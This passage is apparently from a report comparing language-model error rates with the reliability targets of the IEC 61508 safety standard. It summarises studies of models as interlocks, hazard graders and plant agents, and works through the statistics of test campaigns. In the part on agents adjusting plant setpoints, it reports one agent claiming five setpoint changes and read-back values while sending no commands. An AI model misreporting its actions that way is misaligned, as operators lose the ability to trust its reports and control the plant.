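0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻³

This PFD is in the SIL 2 band, but it equals the maximum allowed for the whole trip. The redundant sensors and valves add about 1.8 × 10⁻³, so the complete function would have a PFD of about 6.8 × 10⁻³. It would reduce the risk by a factor of 147, but the vessel needs a factor of 200. The model's dangerous errors would have to fall by more than a third, to a PFD of about 3.2 × 10⁻³, for the trip to meet its target. Even then, the trip would meet only the numerical part of the requirement, because the standard also requires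 systematic capability from the logic.

### One decision a minute

Now suppose a model sets the fuel and air supply of a furnace burner once a minute, and every wrong setting is dangerous. This is continuous control, so the relevant limit is a frequency per hour. If the model makes *r* decisions an hour and each fails dangerously with average probability *q*, then

PFH = *r* × *q*, so *q* = PFH / *r*

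SIL 1 requires a PFH below 10⁻⁵. With 60 decisions an hour, *q* must stay below 10⁻⁵ / 60 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about one error in six million decisions, which is an accuracy of 99.99998 per cent. The limit on *q* is lower still if decisions are more frequent or the required SIL is higher.

| Level | PFH must be below | One decision an hour | One a minute | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
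| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |

The model from the first example, with its 0.5 per cent of dangerous errors, would fail dangerously about once every 3 hours and 20 minutes if it controlled the burner. That frequency is 30,000 times the SIL 1 limit, although the same error rate is in the SIL 2 band in the first example.

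The right unit depends on how often the vessel needs protection, not on how often the model runs. If the vessel's trip consulted a model every minute, the model would make 525,600 decisions a year, but the vessel would still need protection only once in ten years. The function would still be low-demand, so the PFD would still be the right measure. Errors in the other decisions would cause needless shutdowns. A model that wrongly answered "close" in one ordinary minute out of a thousand would stop the plant about ten times a week. Such failures don't count toward the SIL, but they would soon lead the plant's owner to remove the model.

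The limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ is strict partly because the example treats every error as dangerous. Suppose instead that the furnace causes harm only after two wrong minutes in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is *q*², and *q* could rise to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Independence is a risky assumption here. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, studied models that keep earlier exchanges in memory during a long session. They assume a session moves between hidden states, each with its own success rate, so errors can come in clusters. Their experiments with OpenAI and Anthropic models on four datasets suggest that analysts who ignore this dependence may be too confident in their estimates.

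Clustered errors can undo nearly all of the increase in the limit on *q*. If a wrong setting is followed by another half the time, the limit falls from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, only twice the original figure. Clearing the model's memory between decisions would remove one cause of clustering, but it would not help when the model receives the same misleading readings two minutes in a row.

### Why 99 per cent accurate is not a SIL

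Accuracy counts all errors equally, but the PFD depends only on how a model handles demands, which here are overpressures. In a test where 1 per cent of the cases are overpressures and the rest are ordinary readings, a model that always answers "leave open" has 99 per cent accuracy and a PFD of 1, while one that always answers "close" has 1 per cent accuracy and a PFD of 0. If 1,000 of 10,000 cases are overpressures and a model makes 100 errors, half of them missed overpressures, the dangerous errors are 0.5 per cent of all cases, but the PFD is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent.

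Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, are also built for other purposes, and many concentrate on hard questions because easy ones do not separate good models from better ones. Zhao compares this to debugging, in which testers deliberately look for failures, and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which should reproduce normal use. He cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. A score that counts every failed test equally cannot show this difference.

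A test set can also leave out the rare cases that cause most of the danger. The hypothetical figures below show both distortions for one model in the vessel's trip.

| Form of the overpressure | *q*(*x*) | Real demands | Hard-case test | Everyday test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings and log agree | 0.001 | 90% | one third | 99% |
| One transmitter is faulty | 0.02 | 8% | one third | 1% |
| Log wrongly blames the gauge | 0.10 | 2% | one third | none |
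| Average dangerous failure probability | | 0.45% | 4.0% | 0.12% |

The vessel's trip allows its logic a failure probability of about 0.32 per cent, which the model exceeds. The hard-case test overestimates the model's failure probability ninefold, while the everyday test underestimates it almost fourfold, so an engineer who relied on the everyday test would accept the model.

If the real proportions are known, the hard-case result can be corrected by multiplying each row's failure rate by its share of real demands. Zhao describes this as a legitimate way to use failure-seeking tests, but warns that weighting cannot replace missing observations. The everyday test result cannot be corrected, because the test contains no log in which the gauge is wrongly blamed.

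Testing a few cases of a rare kind is only slightly better than testing none. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, and only six of the tests belong to the rarest class. If real demands occur in the same proportions, the result supports a PFD of about 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence. If the rare class instead makes up 10.2 per cent of real demands, not 0.2 per cent, the supported PFD rises to about 0.04, because six passes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39 per cent in that class. This PFD is 40 times as high and falls in SIL 1, whereas the original was at the edge of SIL 3. Passing 300 more tests of the rare class would reduce it to about 0.002.

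## How often do language models fail in the tasks measured so far?

Few experiments measure how often a model fails dangerously on each kind of demand, which the PFD formula requires. Most published figures are success rates on office work, programming and exam questions. A few recent studies test something closer to a safety function, and the closest uses a model as an interlock.

### Allowing and denying machine commands

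An interlock is a rule that blocks an action while the action would be dangerous. For example, a machine may have to stay still while something interrupts its light curtain, a row of light beams that detects a hand or body in the opening. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested whether language models can apply such rules to commands that an operator types into a chat window. The command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the curtain is clear, but the model must refuse it when the curtain is interrupted. The command is identical in both cases, so a model that sees nothing else can get both right only by luck.

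The test had 50 cases, each combining a command with a set of machine readings. The right answer was "deny" in 33 cases and "allow" in 17. Thirty cases formed 15 pairs. Each pair gave the same command in two machine states that called for opposite answers, and it counted as correct only if the model got both right. In twelve pairs, the two states differed in a single reading, such as a door lock or a tank level. The cases covered a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The researchers took the filling station's rules from a real controller program and wrote the rules for the other two. They tested four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all from 2025 or earlier. They asked each question five times and scored the most frequent answer.

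Each model saw every case in three versions: the command alone, the command with the rules, and the command with the rules and the machine readings. On the command alone, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small 24B denied everything. Their accuracies were 34 and 66 per cent, although neither could tell a safe case from an unsafe one. A test with more safe commands than unsafe ones would have reversed their ranking. Adding the rules without the readings didn't help any model tell the paired cases apart. The table below shows the results with both the rules and the readings. Its last two columns are calculated from the accuracies and denial rates that Taukoor and colleagues report.

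| Model | Correct cases (of 50) | Correct pairs (of 15) | Unsafe commands allowed (of 33) | Safe commands denied (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 48 | 13 | 1 (3%) | 1 (6%) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43 | 11 | 4 (12%) | 3 (18%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 0 | 1 (3%) | 15 (88%) |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 4 | 20 (61%) | 2 (12%) |

Allowing an unsafe command is the dangerous failure here, so the fourth column resembles a PFD. Mistral Small and Llama both have a rate of one in 33. Llama achieves this by denying 47 of the 50 commands, so an operator would soon switch it off. Mistral Small does it mostly by distinguishing safe commands from unsafe ones. The researchers checked this by swapping the two sets of readings within each pair, which reverses the correct answers. Mistral Small then correctly reversed both answers in 14 of the 15 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in 4 and Llama in 1.

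With one miss in 33, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 16 per cent. Scoring the majority of five answers may also make the models look more reliable than they would be in an interlock that queries them only once. When Mistral Small was given the readings, its five answers agreed in 45 of the 50 cases.

The test was also easy in other ways. The readings were correct, up to date and plainly named, with no irrelevant data around them and no operators' log that contradicted them. However, the models are much smaller than those the leading developers now sell, and a larger model would probably do better. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 50 cases right. Because the same rules had defined the right answers, this shows only that the readings and rules were enough to settle every case.

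A separate part of the study tested the two Mistral models on commands that are dangerous for other reasons, giving them the rules but no readings. Thirty-five commands asked for a value outside the permitted range, which a model can detect by comparing two numbers. Mistral 7B denied 32, allowed two and gave no usable verdict on one. Mistral Small denied all 35, but it also denied 18 of 49 harmless commands. Another 87 commands asked the system to bypass a protection; Mistral 7B denied 69 and Mistral Small denied 85. Ten commands merely claimed that somebody had approved the action, as an operator in a hurry might, and Mistral 7B denied one of them.

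Developers also publish guard models, which screen text for harmful requests. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose danger depended on the state of the machine. IBM's Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of the 49 harmless commands. Neither model received any readings from the machine, so Granite Guardian's 12 correct flags can't have been based on the machine's state.

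### Mistakes made before the machine runs

Engineers can also use language models earlier in safety work, when they decide how reliable a safety function has to be. Machinery builders often use the standard ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. To find the level a hazard requires, an engineer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. A fixed chart assigns one of the five levels to each of the eight combinations.

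*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), a study from a company in the TÜV Austria group, tested six models on this task: Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. All six work through intermediate steps before they answer. One set of 100 scenarios used wording close to the standards and named the three risk factors. For another 100, a safety engineer described the hazards in shop-floor language without the standard's terms. The study ran each model on both sets with six kinds of prompt, five times for each kind. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the level that the chart gives.

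On the standard wording, accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. With no guidance, o3-mini got 45 per cent right. Models told to reason step by step, but not given the rules behind the chart, scored between 40 per cent (Claude Opus 4.1) and 99 per cent (GPT-5 mini). When the prompt included those rules, every model scored at least 92 per cent, and several reached 99.

The engineer's wording was harder. Without guidance several models scored between 55 and 60 per cent. Adding the rules restored most of the loss, and one version of the prompt also supplied up to three similar scenarios, with their answers, from a database. With the rules and the examples, the scores spread out:

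| Model | Correct levels, engineer's wording |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99% |
| o4-mini | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72% |
| o3-mini | 70% |

DeepSeek Reasoner had scored 92 per cent with the rules and step-by-step instructions, so the examples seem to have lowered its score. Some examples resembled the scenario in wording but differed from it in risk. If an example called avoidance "scarcely possible", a model might apply the same rating to a hazard that people could avoid, and raise the level from b to c or from d to e.

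Choosing too high a level wastes money, while choosing too low a level leaves the machine with a safety function that is too weak. The accuracy scores count both errors equally. Scenarios at level e show some of the dangerous errors, because any wrong answer there is too low. With the rules in the prompt, the models correctly classified every level e scenario in the standard wording and nearly all of those in the engineer's wording, except that DeepSeek Reasoner did worse when it received the examples. The dangerous error rate is therefore probably lower than the total error rate. But 100 scenarios spread over five levels leave few at each, and a single engineer wrote the whole second set.

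A wrong performance level is a systematic fault in the specification, not a failure on demand, and every machine built to that specification inherits it. Errors in safety software written by a model are systematic faults too. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) checked 450 construction safety scripts written by language models against the rules of the US workplace safety agency, OSHA. Some scripts ran without any error message but applied the rule wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small older model, had the lowest share of these silent failures, at 35.3 per cent of its scripts that ran (95 per cent interval 26 to 45 per cent). Even this lowest share was due in large part to the model's poor general ability. Unlike a crash, a silent failure doesn't alert the user, so it resembles a valve that seizes unnoticed.

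### What the newest models do at a physical limit

The models in the interlock audit and the performance-level study are no longer the strongest available. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested whether twelve newer models would reject engineering designs that physics rules out (*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, 2026). The designs were for steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and turbine disks, which burst above a certain speed. Two conventional solvers independently calculated each limit, and Yang and Wang then set the load or speed a known percentage above or below it.

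The models had to calculate several quantities for each design and give one status for the whole reply, "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt didn't warn them that some designs were impossible. If software reads only the status, "solved" for an impossible design is the dangerous error, and "cannot solve" for a sound one is a false alarm. The main set had 38 impossible designs and 38 sound ones.

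| Model | Impossible designs missed (of 38) | Sound designs flagged (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 9 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33 | 0 |

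The counts of missed designs include calls that produced no answer. Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer in 15 of its 17 misses, mostly because it reached the 45-minute time limit.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the misses. When Yang and Wang asked only for the limit, even the least precise model had a typical error of 0.014 per cent. Yet Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 accepted beams loaded 10 to 30 per cent beyond collapse. Those two models and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly accepted 74 designs. In 27 of those cases, all from the two Opus models, the model stated or printed the violation and still reported "solved".

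The error rate also changed with the question. On 40 new impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer. Asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 and wrongly rejected none of 40 sound designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected all 20 impossible beams under the short question. An engineer who tested Opus 5 with the yes-or-no question would therefore have measured a failure rate of zero, but if they then deployed it with a form to fill in, it would have accepted about half of the impossible designs.

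Prompts that discourage guessing can reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other. When told that a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would gain one, Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to all 18, with no false alarms. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 16 of 20 sound beams.

Some of the misses are open to dispute. If a reader treats the printed figures as rounded, a beam that is 1 per cent over its limit may be feasible, and the original problems did not state one assumption about the beam's middle support. Six of the beams were impossible under every reading the researchers checked. Opus 5 rejected one of the six and Opus 4.8 none, while Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6 Astra rejected all six. Results also varied between sessions. Over about ten days, Opus 5 was given the same 20 impossible beams three times under the ordinary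 instructions and rejected one, then three, then none.

### Agents that carry out tasks

An agent is a language model that can use tools to act over several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably 15 models do this, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two tests. GAIA had 165 tasks that need web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made one in five tool calls fail.

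The consistency measure gives each task the score (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. A task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one solved in three of five scores 0.04. The measure therefore distinguishes an agent that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails unpredictably at the same overall rate.

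Outcome consistency stayed low for all 15 models, including the most recent, and often fell as models grew larger. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents handled failed tool calls well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Their stated confidence matched their success rates better than before. On GAIA, though, it was no better as a guide to which answers were wrong, and a system needs that guide to hand doubtful cases to a person.

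The newest models broke rules on τ-bench far less often than older ones, and most of the violations were mild, which could reassure a plant owner. Wrong refunds and charges were the most common violations. However, another language model judged the severity, and such judgments can be unreliable. Earlier researchers had also found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26, on which accuracy was markedly higher. A published failure rate for an agent may therefore include many failures caused by errors in the test.

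Rabanser and colleagues borrow their approach from safety engineering and cite SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. The standard's limit for functions that seldom have to act is 10⁻⁴, which is ten times as high.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs in which agents adjusted the setpoints of a working plant, such as its supply air temperature. Ordinary software with fixed limits checked every command and refused 25 of the 61, or 41 per cent. Fifteen of the refused commands tried to change a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded the total change allowed, and one was too large a step. Many of the refused commands hardly count as errors in engineering judgement, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting the chilled-water setpoint that the agents kept trying to change. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of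 the 14 runs.

The agents' reports about the plant were less dependable. With the model GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 per cent of the factual claims in a run were not supported by the evidence available at that point. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data before every reply, the share was 4 to 19 per cent. An unsupported claim can still be true, but in one run an agent sent no command for over three hours while it reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back.

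*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers a simpler job, in which a model turns a user's request into a sequence of production steps. For 50 requests, 88 per cent of the sequences ran successfully and achieved the goal, and the other six failed.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant with a reactor, a distillation column and eleven safety functions that a language model agent could not bypass. The agent had to deal with faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling, before the plant had to shut down. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a shutdown. When the agent's proposals were checked in some way, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B reduced the number to between five and eight. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 shutdowns when nothing checked its proposals, 15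 when a second call to the same model judged them, and 7 when fixed rules did.

A stop usually means that one of the eleven safety functions worked, so five stops in 20 runs do not amount to a failure rate of 25 per cent. The count also includes runs in which the simulation's numerical solver broke down. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have saved production. The figure measures how often the agent leaves a fault for the safety functions to handle, not whether those functions would fail.

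METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure of the length of task a model completes half the time, and the length it completes 80 per cent of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Even at the 80 per cent level, the failure rate is 0.2, which is twice the highest PFD that counts for any SIL. Progress on this measure means that models finish longer tasks at the same failure rate. A model will fail less often on shorter tasks, but these task lengths alone aren't enough to work out how much less.

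### Where the error rate comes close to zero

A few of these results are nearly perfect, in most cases because the prompt contains all the information needed for the answer and the model has to make a single decision. For performance levels, for example, once the scenario names the three risk factors and the prompt supplies the chart's rules, the model only has to look up one of eight combinations. Accuracy dropped when an engineer's prose implied the factors without naming them.

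Yang and Wang produced a similar effect by adding a reference sheet that gave each design's limit and stated whether the load or speed was above or below it. The three models they tested this way then rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs in one answer format and all 80 in another. Because the sheet already included the comparison, the models may only have repeated it. One of them, GPT-6-Luna, still declined about half of the sound disks.

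Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the 15 interlock pairs, even though it had every rule and every reading. Where full information is enough for a language model to succeed, a few lines of conventional code would usually be enough too, as they were for the 50 interlock cases.

That explanation doesn't fit the results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, because nobody gave them the limit or warned them that a design might be impossible. They rejected all 70 impossible designs and flagged none of the 70 sound ones, counting a further set with violations as small as 0.01 per cent. They had to work out the limit, compare it with the load and act on the comparison, much as a trip does. Opus 4.8 had failed at this in 33 of 38 cases. The task was still tidy, because each design had exact data, a single limit and one right answer, and there was no valve log to confuse matters.

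### The measured rates beside the SIL scale

The table below lists some of these failure rates beside the SIL band for functions that act at most once a year, assuming that every error is dangerous and that the test cases match real use.

| Task | Model | Errors | Failure rate | SIL band | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny a command, readings supplied | Mistral Small 24B | 2 of 50 | 4% | SIL 1 | Taukoor and colleagues |
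| Same | Qwen 2.5 14B | 7 of 50 | 14% | none | Taukoor and colleagues |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 50 | 32% | none | Taukoor and colleagues |
| Grade a machine hazard, engineer's wording, rules and examples supplied | Claude Opus 4.1 | average of five runs | 1% | SIL 1, at the edge of SIL 2 | *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* |
| Same | DeepSeek Reasoner | average of five runs | 28% | none | *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* |
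| Reject an impossible design in a full answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 70 | none seen | supports SIL 1 | Yang and Wang |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 70 | 1.4% | SIL 1 | Yang and Wang |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 28 of 38 | 74% | none | Yang and Wang |
| Say only whether a design is feasible | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 40 | none seen | supports SIL 1 | Yang and Wang |
| Make factual claims about a plant | GPT-5.6 Sol | varies by run | 4–19% | SIL 1 to none | *Narrow and Deep* |
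| Plan a production sequence | several-step LLM planner | 6 of 50 | 12% | none | *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* |
| Write a construction-safety script that runs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | silent failures only | 35% | none | *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* |
| Any task at METR's 80 per cent horizon | any | by definition | 20% | none | METR |

Even if a model succeeds 70 times in a row, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 4 per cent. That limit falls in the SIL 1 range.

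Neither assumption behind the table holds. Llama's results contradict the first, because 15 of its 16 errors were needless denials. If only dangerous errors count, its error rate among unsafe commands is 3 per cent, which moves it from no band into SIL 1, though it is no more useful. Whether a false claim about a plant is dangerous depends on what the claim is about. A false report that a valve has closed could be fatal, while a wrong figure for yesterday's energy use endangers nobody.

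Neither study has the mix of cases found in a working plant. Two thirds of the commands in the interlock audit were unsafe, and half of Yang and Wang's beams and disks were impossible. These proportions matter less when the error rate is calculated over the unsafe cases alone, but the mix within those cases is also artificial. Yang and Wang deliberately put many of their designs close to the limit, where mistakes are likelier, which may make the models look worse than they would in use. The audit gave the models clean and complete readings, which makes them look better. Nobody has measured how often each kind of case occurs in a real plant, so the size of the correction is unknown for both studies.

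Using the scale for functions that act at most once a year is also generous, because an interlock on typed commands may well face an unsafe command every month. At Mistral Small's rate of one miss in 33, about 0.36 unsafe commands a year would get through, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That is four times the upper limit for SIL 1 on the scale for functions that act more than once a year.

The logic in the vessel's trip is allowed one miss in about 310 demands. The audit gave each model 33 unsafe commands, and the longest error-free record on the beams and disks covers 70 impossible designs, so neither test was large enough to show a failure rate that low.

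## How much testing would show that a model meets a target?

A model that handled 33 overpressures without a miss might meet the target for the vessel's logic, or it might have been lucky. A model that misses one in twenty would pass all 33 tests nearly a fifth of the time. The number of tests needed to show that the model meets the target depends on the target, how sure the engineer wants to be and how many failures the tests produce.

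### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a model's true PFD is *p*, that the test cases follow the operational profile, and that the outcome of one test has no influence on the next. The model passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineer chooses *n* so that a model with a PFD of *p* or worse would pass them all at most one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

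After about 3/*p* tests without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below *p*. This approximation uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. For 99 per cent confidence, the number of tests rises to about 4.6/*p*, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

The same reasoning covers functions that work continuously. If dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), and 95 per cent confidence takes *T* ≈ 3/λ hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give these figures for the upper limit of each SIL band:

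| To enter | PFD below | Failure-free demands, 95% (99%) | PFH below | Failure-free hours, 95% (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 (46) | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ (4.6 × 10⁵) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 (460) | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ (4.6 × 10⁶) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 (4,600) | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ (4.6 × 10⁷) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 (46,000) | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ (4.6 × 10⁸) |

The failure-free operating time required ranges from 34 years for SIL 1 to 34,000 years for SIL 4. The logic in the vessel's trip, with an allowed failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻³ per demand, would have to handle about 940 overpressures without a failure.

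A model has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing all 3/*p* tests. If its true PFD is half the target, it has a 22 per cent chance of passing. At a tenth of the target the chance is 74 per cent, and for a 95 per cent chance the PFD must be nearly sixty times lower than the target. A failed campaign is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe, but the engineer still can't claim that the model meets the target.

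### When the model fails a test

A test campaign can continue after a dangerous failure, but more tests are then needed to support the same claim. The table gives the total number of tests needed at 95 per cent confidence for each number of dangerous failures.

| Dangerous failures seen | Tests for a PFD below 10⁻³ | Tests for the vessel's logic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 940 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 1,480 |
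| 2 | 6,300 | 1,970 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 3,290 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 5,300 |

Even in the last row, the model's observed failure rate has to be about 6 × 10⁻⁴, well under the target. Zhao gives an example with a less demanding target, in which a customer-support model must show a serious-failure probability below 2.5 per cent. Its estimated probability from testing is 1.8 per cent, with an upper 95 per cent bound of 2.9 per cent. Zhao concludes that the evidence does not support acceptance, although the model may well be good enough.

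Before testing starts, the engineer must fix the stopping rule, which sets how many failures to accept and after how many tests. Suppose the plan is 3,000 tests without a failure, but the model fails once and the engineer continues to 4,740. A model with a PFD of exactly 10⁻³ now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. If the engineer also allows an extension to 6,300 tests after a second failure, it rises to 9.4 per cent. Each extension uses the right number from the table, but the overall procedure no longer gives 95 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Wright published conservative stopping rules for safety-critical software in 1997 to deal with such decisions.

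All of this assumes that the model stays the same throughout. Engineers usually want to repair the cause of a failure, and the repaired system is a new one. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had ten faults repaired. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but they would expect the repaired one to go on failing because of faults that nobody has found yet. They conclude that any failure resets the count to zero. That is too strict if nobody changes the system, as the table shows, but it is right once somebody does, for example by rewording a language model's instructions after a failure.

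### The statistical annex of IEC 61508

Annex D in the standard's seventh part briefly covers this method. It is informative, so nobody has to follow it, and it applies to software that already exists and has a record of operation, for which a developer might claim "proven in use". Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table. At 95 per cent confidence, the annex gives 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. These are ten times the entry figures above because they are set for the strict end of each band. One entry, 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99 per cent confidence, must be a misprint, because the figure at 95 per cent is higher, at 3 × 10⁶ hours.

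The vessel's whole trip needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, which is inside the SIL 2 band. The entry figure of 300 demands would support only 10⁻², and the annex's 3,000 would support 10⁻³, which is five times better than necessary. An engineer should instead divide 3 by the PFD that the function needs.

Ladkin and Littlewood think the annex gives sparse and sometimes misleading help. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply want to put in their operating hours and read off a SIL. One such claim cites 10⁸ failure-free hours logged by an operating system, three times what the table requires for SIL 3. Those hours can't be used directly, because the operating system keeps information in memory from startup to shutdown. The whole sequence of inputs it receives in between is therefore a single test, and almost no such sequence occurs twice. To use the hours, the developer would have to show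 that future sequences will follow the same distribution, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would do that.

The mathematics holds only if failures are independent, equally likely at every demand, and always noticed. The software must also start each demand from a known state, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, because similar ones can still differ in an input that causes a disastrous failure. For example, some programs stop doing their job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. Operating records normally don't include that combination, so a new plant that occasionally produces it will have failures that the record never showed. Ladkin and Littlewood also assume a deterministic program, which a language model often is not.

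Some protection systems in nuclear power plants come close to meeting the conditions. Such a system starts from a fixed state, follows the plant's readings over a short period, shuts the reactor down if necessary and then resets itself. One incident therefore can't influence how it handles the next, and the whole sequence of readings counts as one input. Testers can also simulate thousands of incidents for which they already know the right answer. Ladkin and Littlewood believe it should be routine to show assessors that safety software meets its share of the reliability target, but they know of very few cases in any industry where anyone has done so.

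Daniels and Tudor doubt that the conditions hold for most software. In one of their examples, a program counts its own runs in a variable that overflows after 65,535. It passes 65,535 tests in a row, enough for SIL 4 at 99 per cent confidence, and then fails the next one. In another, a program runs for four years without failure even though it can't handle 29 February. They accept that the method may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory between uses. For everything else they prefer careful development and mathematical proof. The aviation software standard DO-178C also assigns no failure rate to software. Daniels and Tudor point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software written to that standard or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly.

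The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that the conditions are strict. The critics' alternative is less useful for language models because it depends on written requirements and proof, and little of either is available for a model. However, a model meets one condition better than most software. If its parameters never change and each demand opens a new session, nothing carries over from one demand to the next, and it has no counter to overflow. It could still give a wrong answer when the input is a log dated 29 February.

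### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 showed how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a sound estimate requires more than one.

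They also asked whether finding and removing faults would be quicker. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception that matters for the vessel. The amount of testing required depends on the number of inputs, so a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them fast needs far less testing time. They calculate the following times for the same target of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

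| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten a second | 1.14 million years |
| One a minute | 1,900 years |
| One an hour | 32 years |
| One a day | 1.3 years |
| One a month | 16 days |

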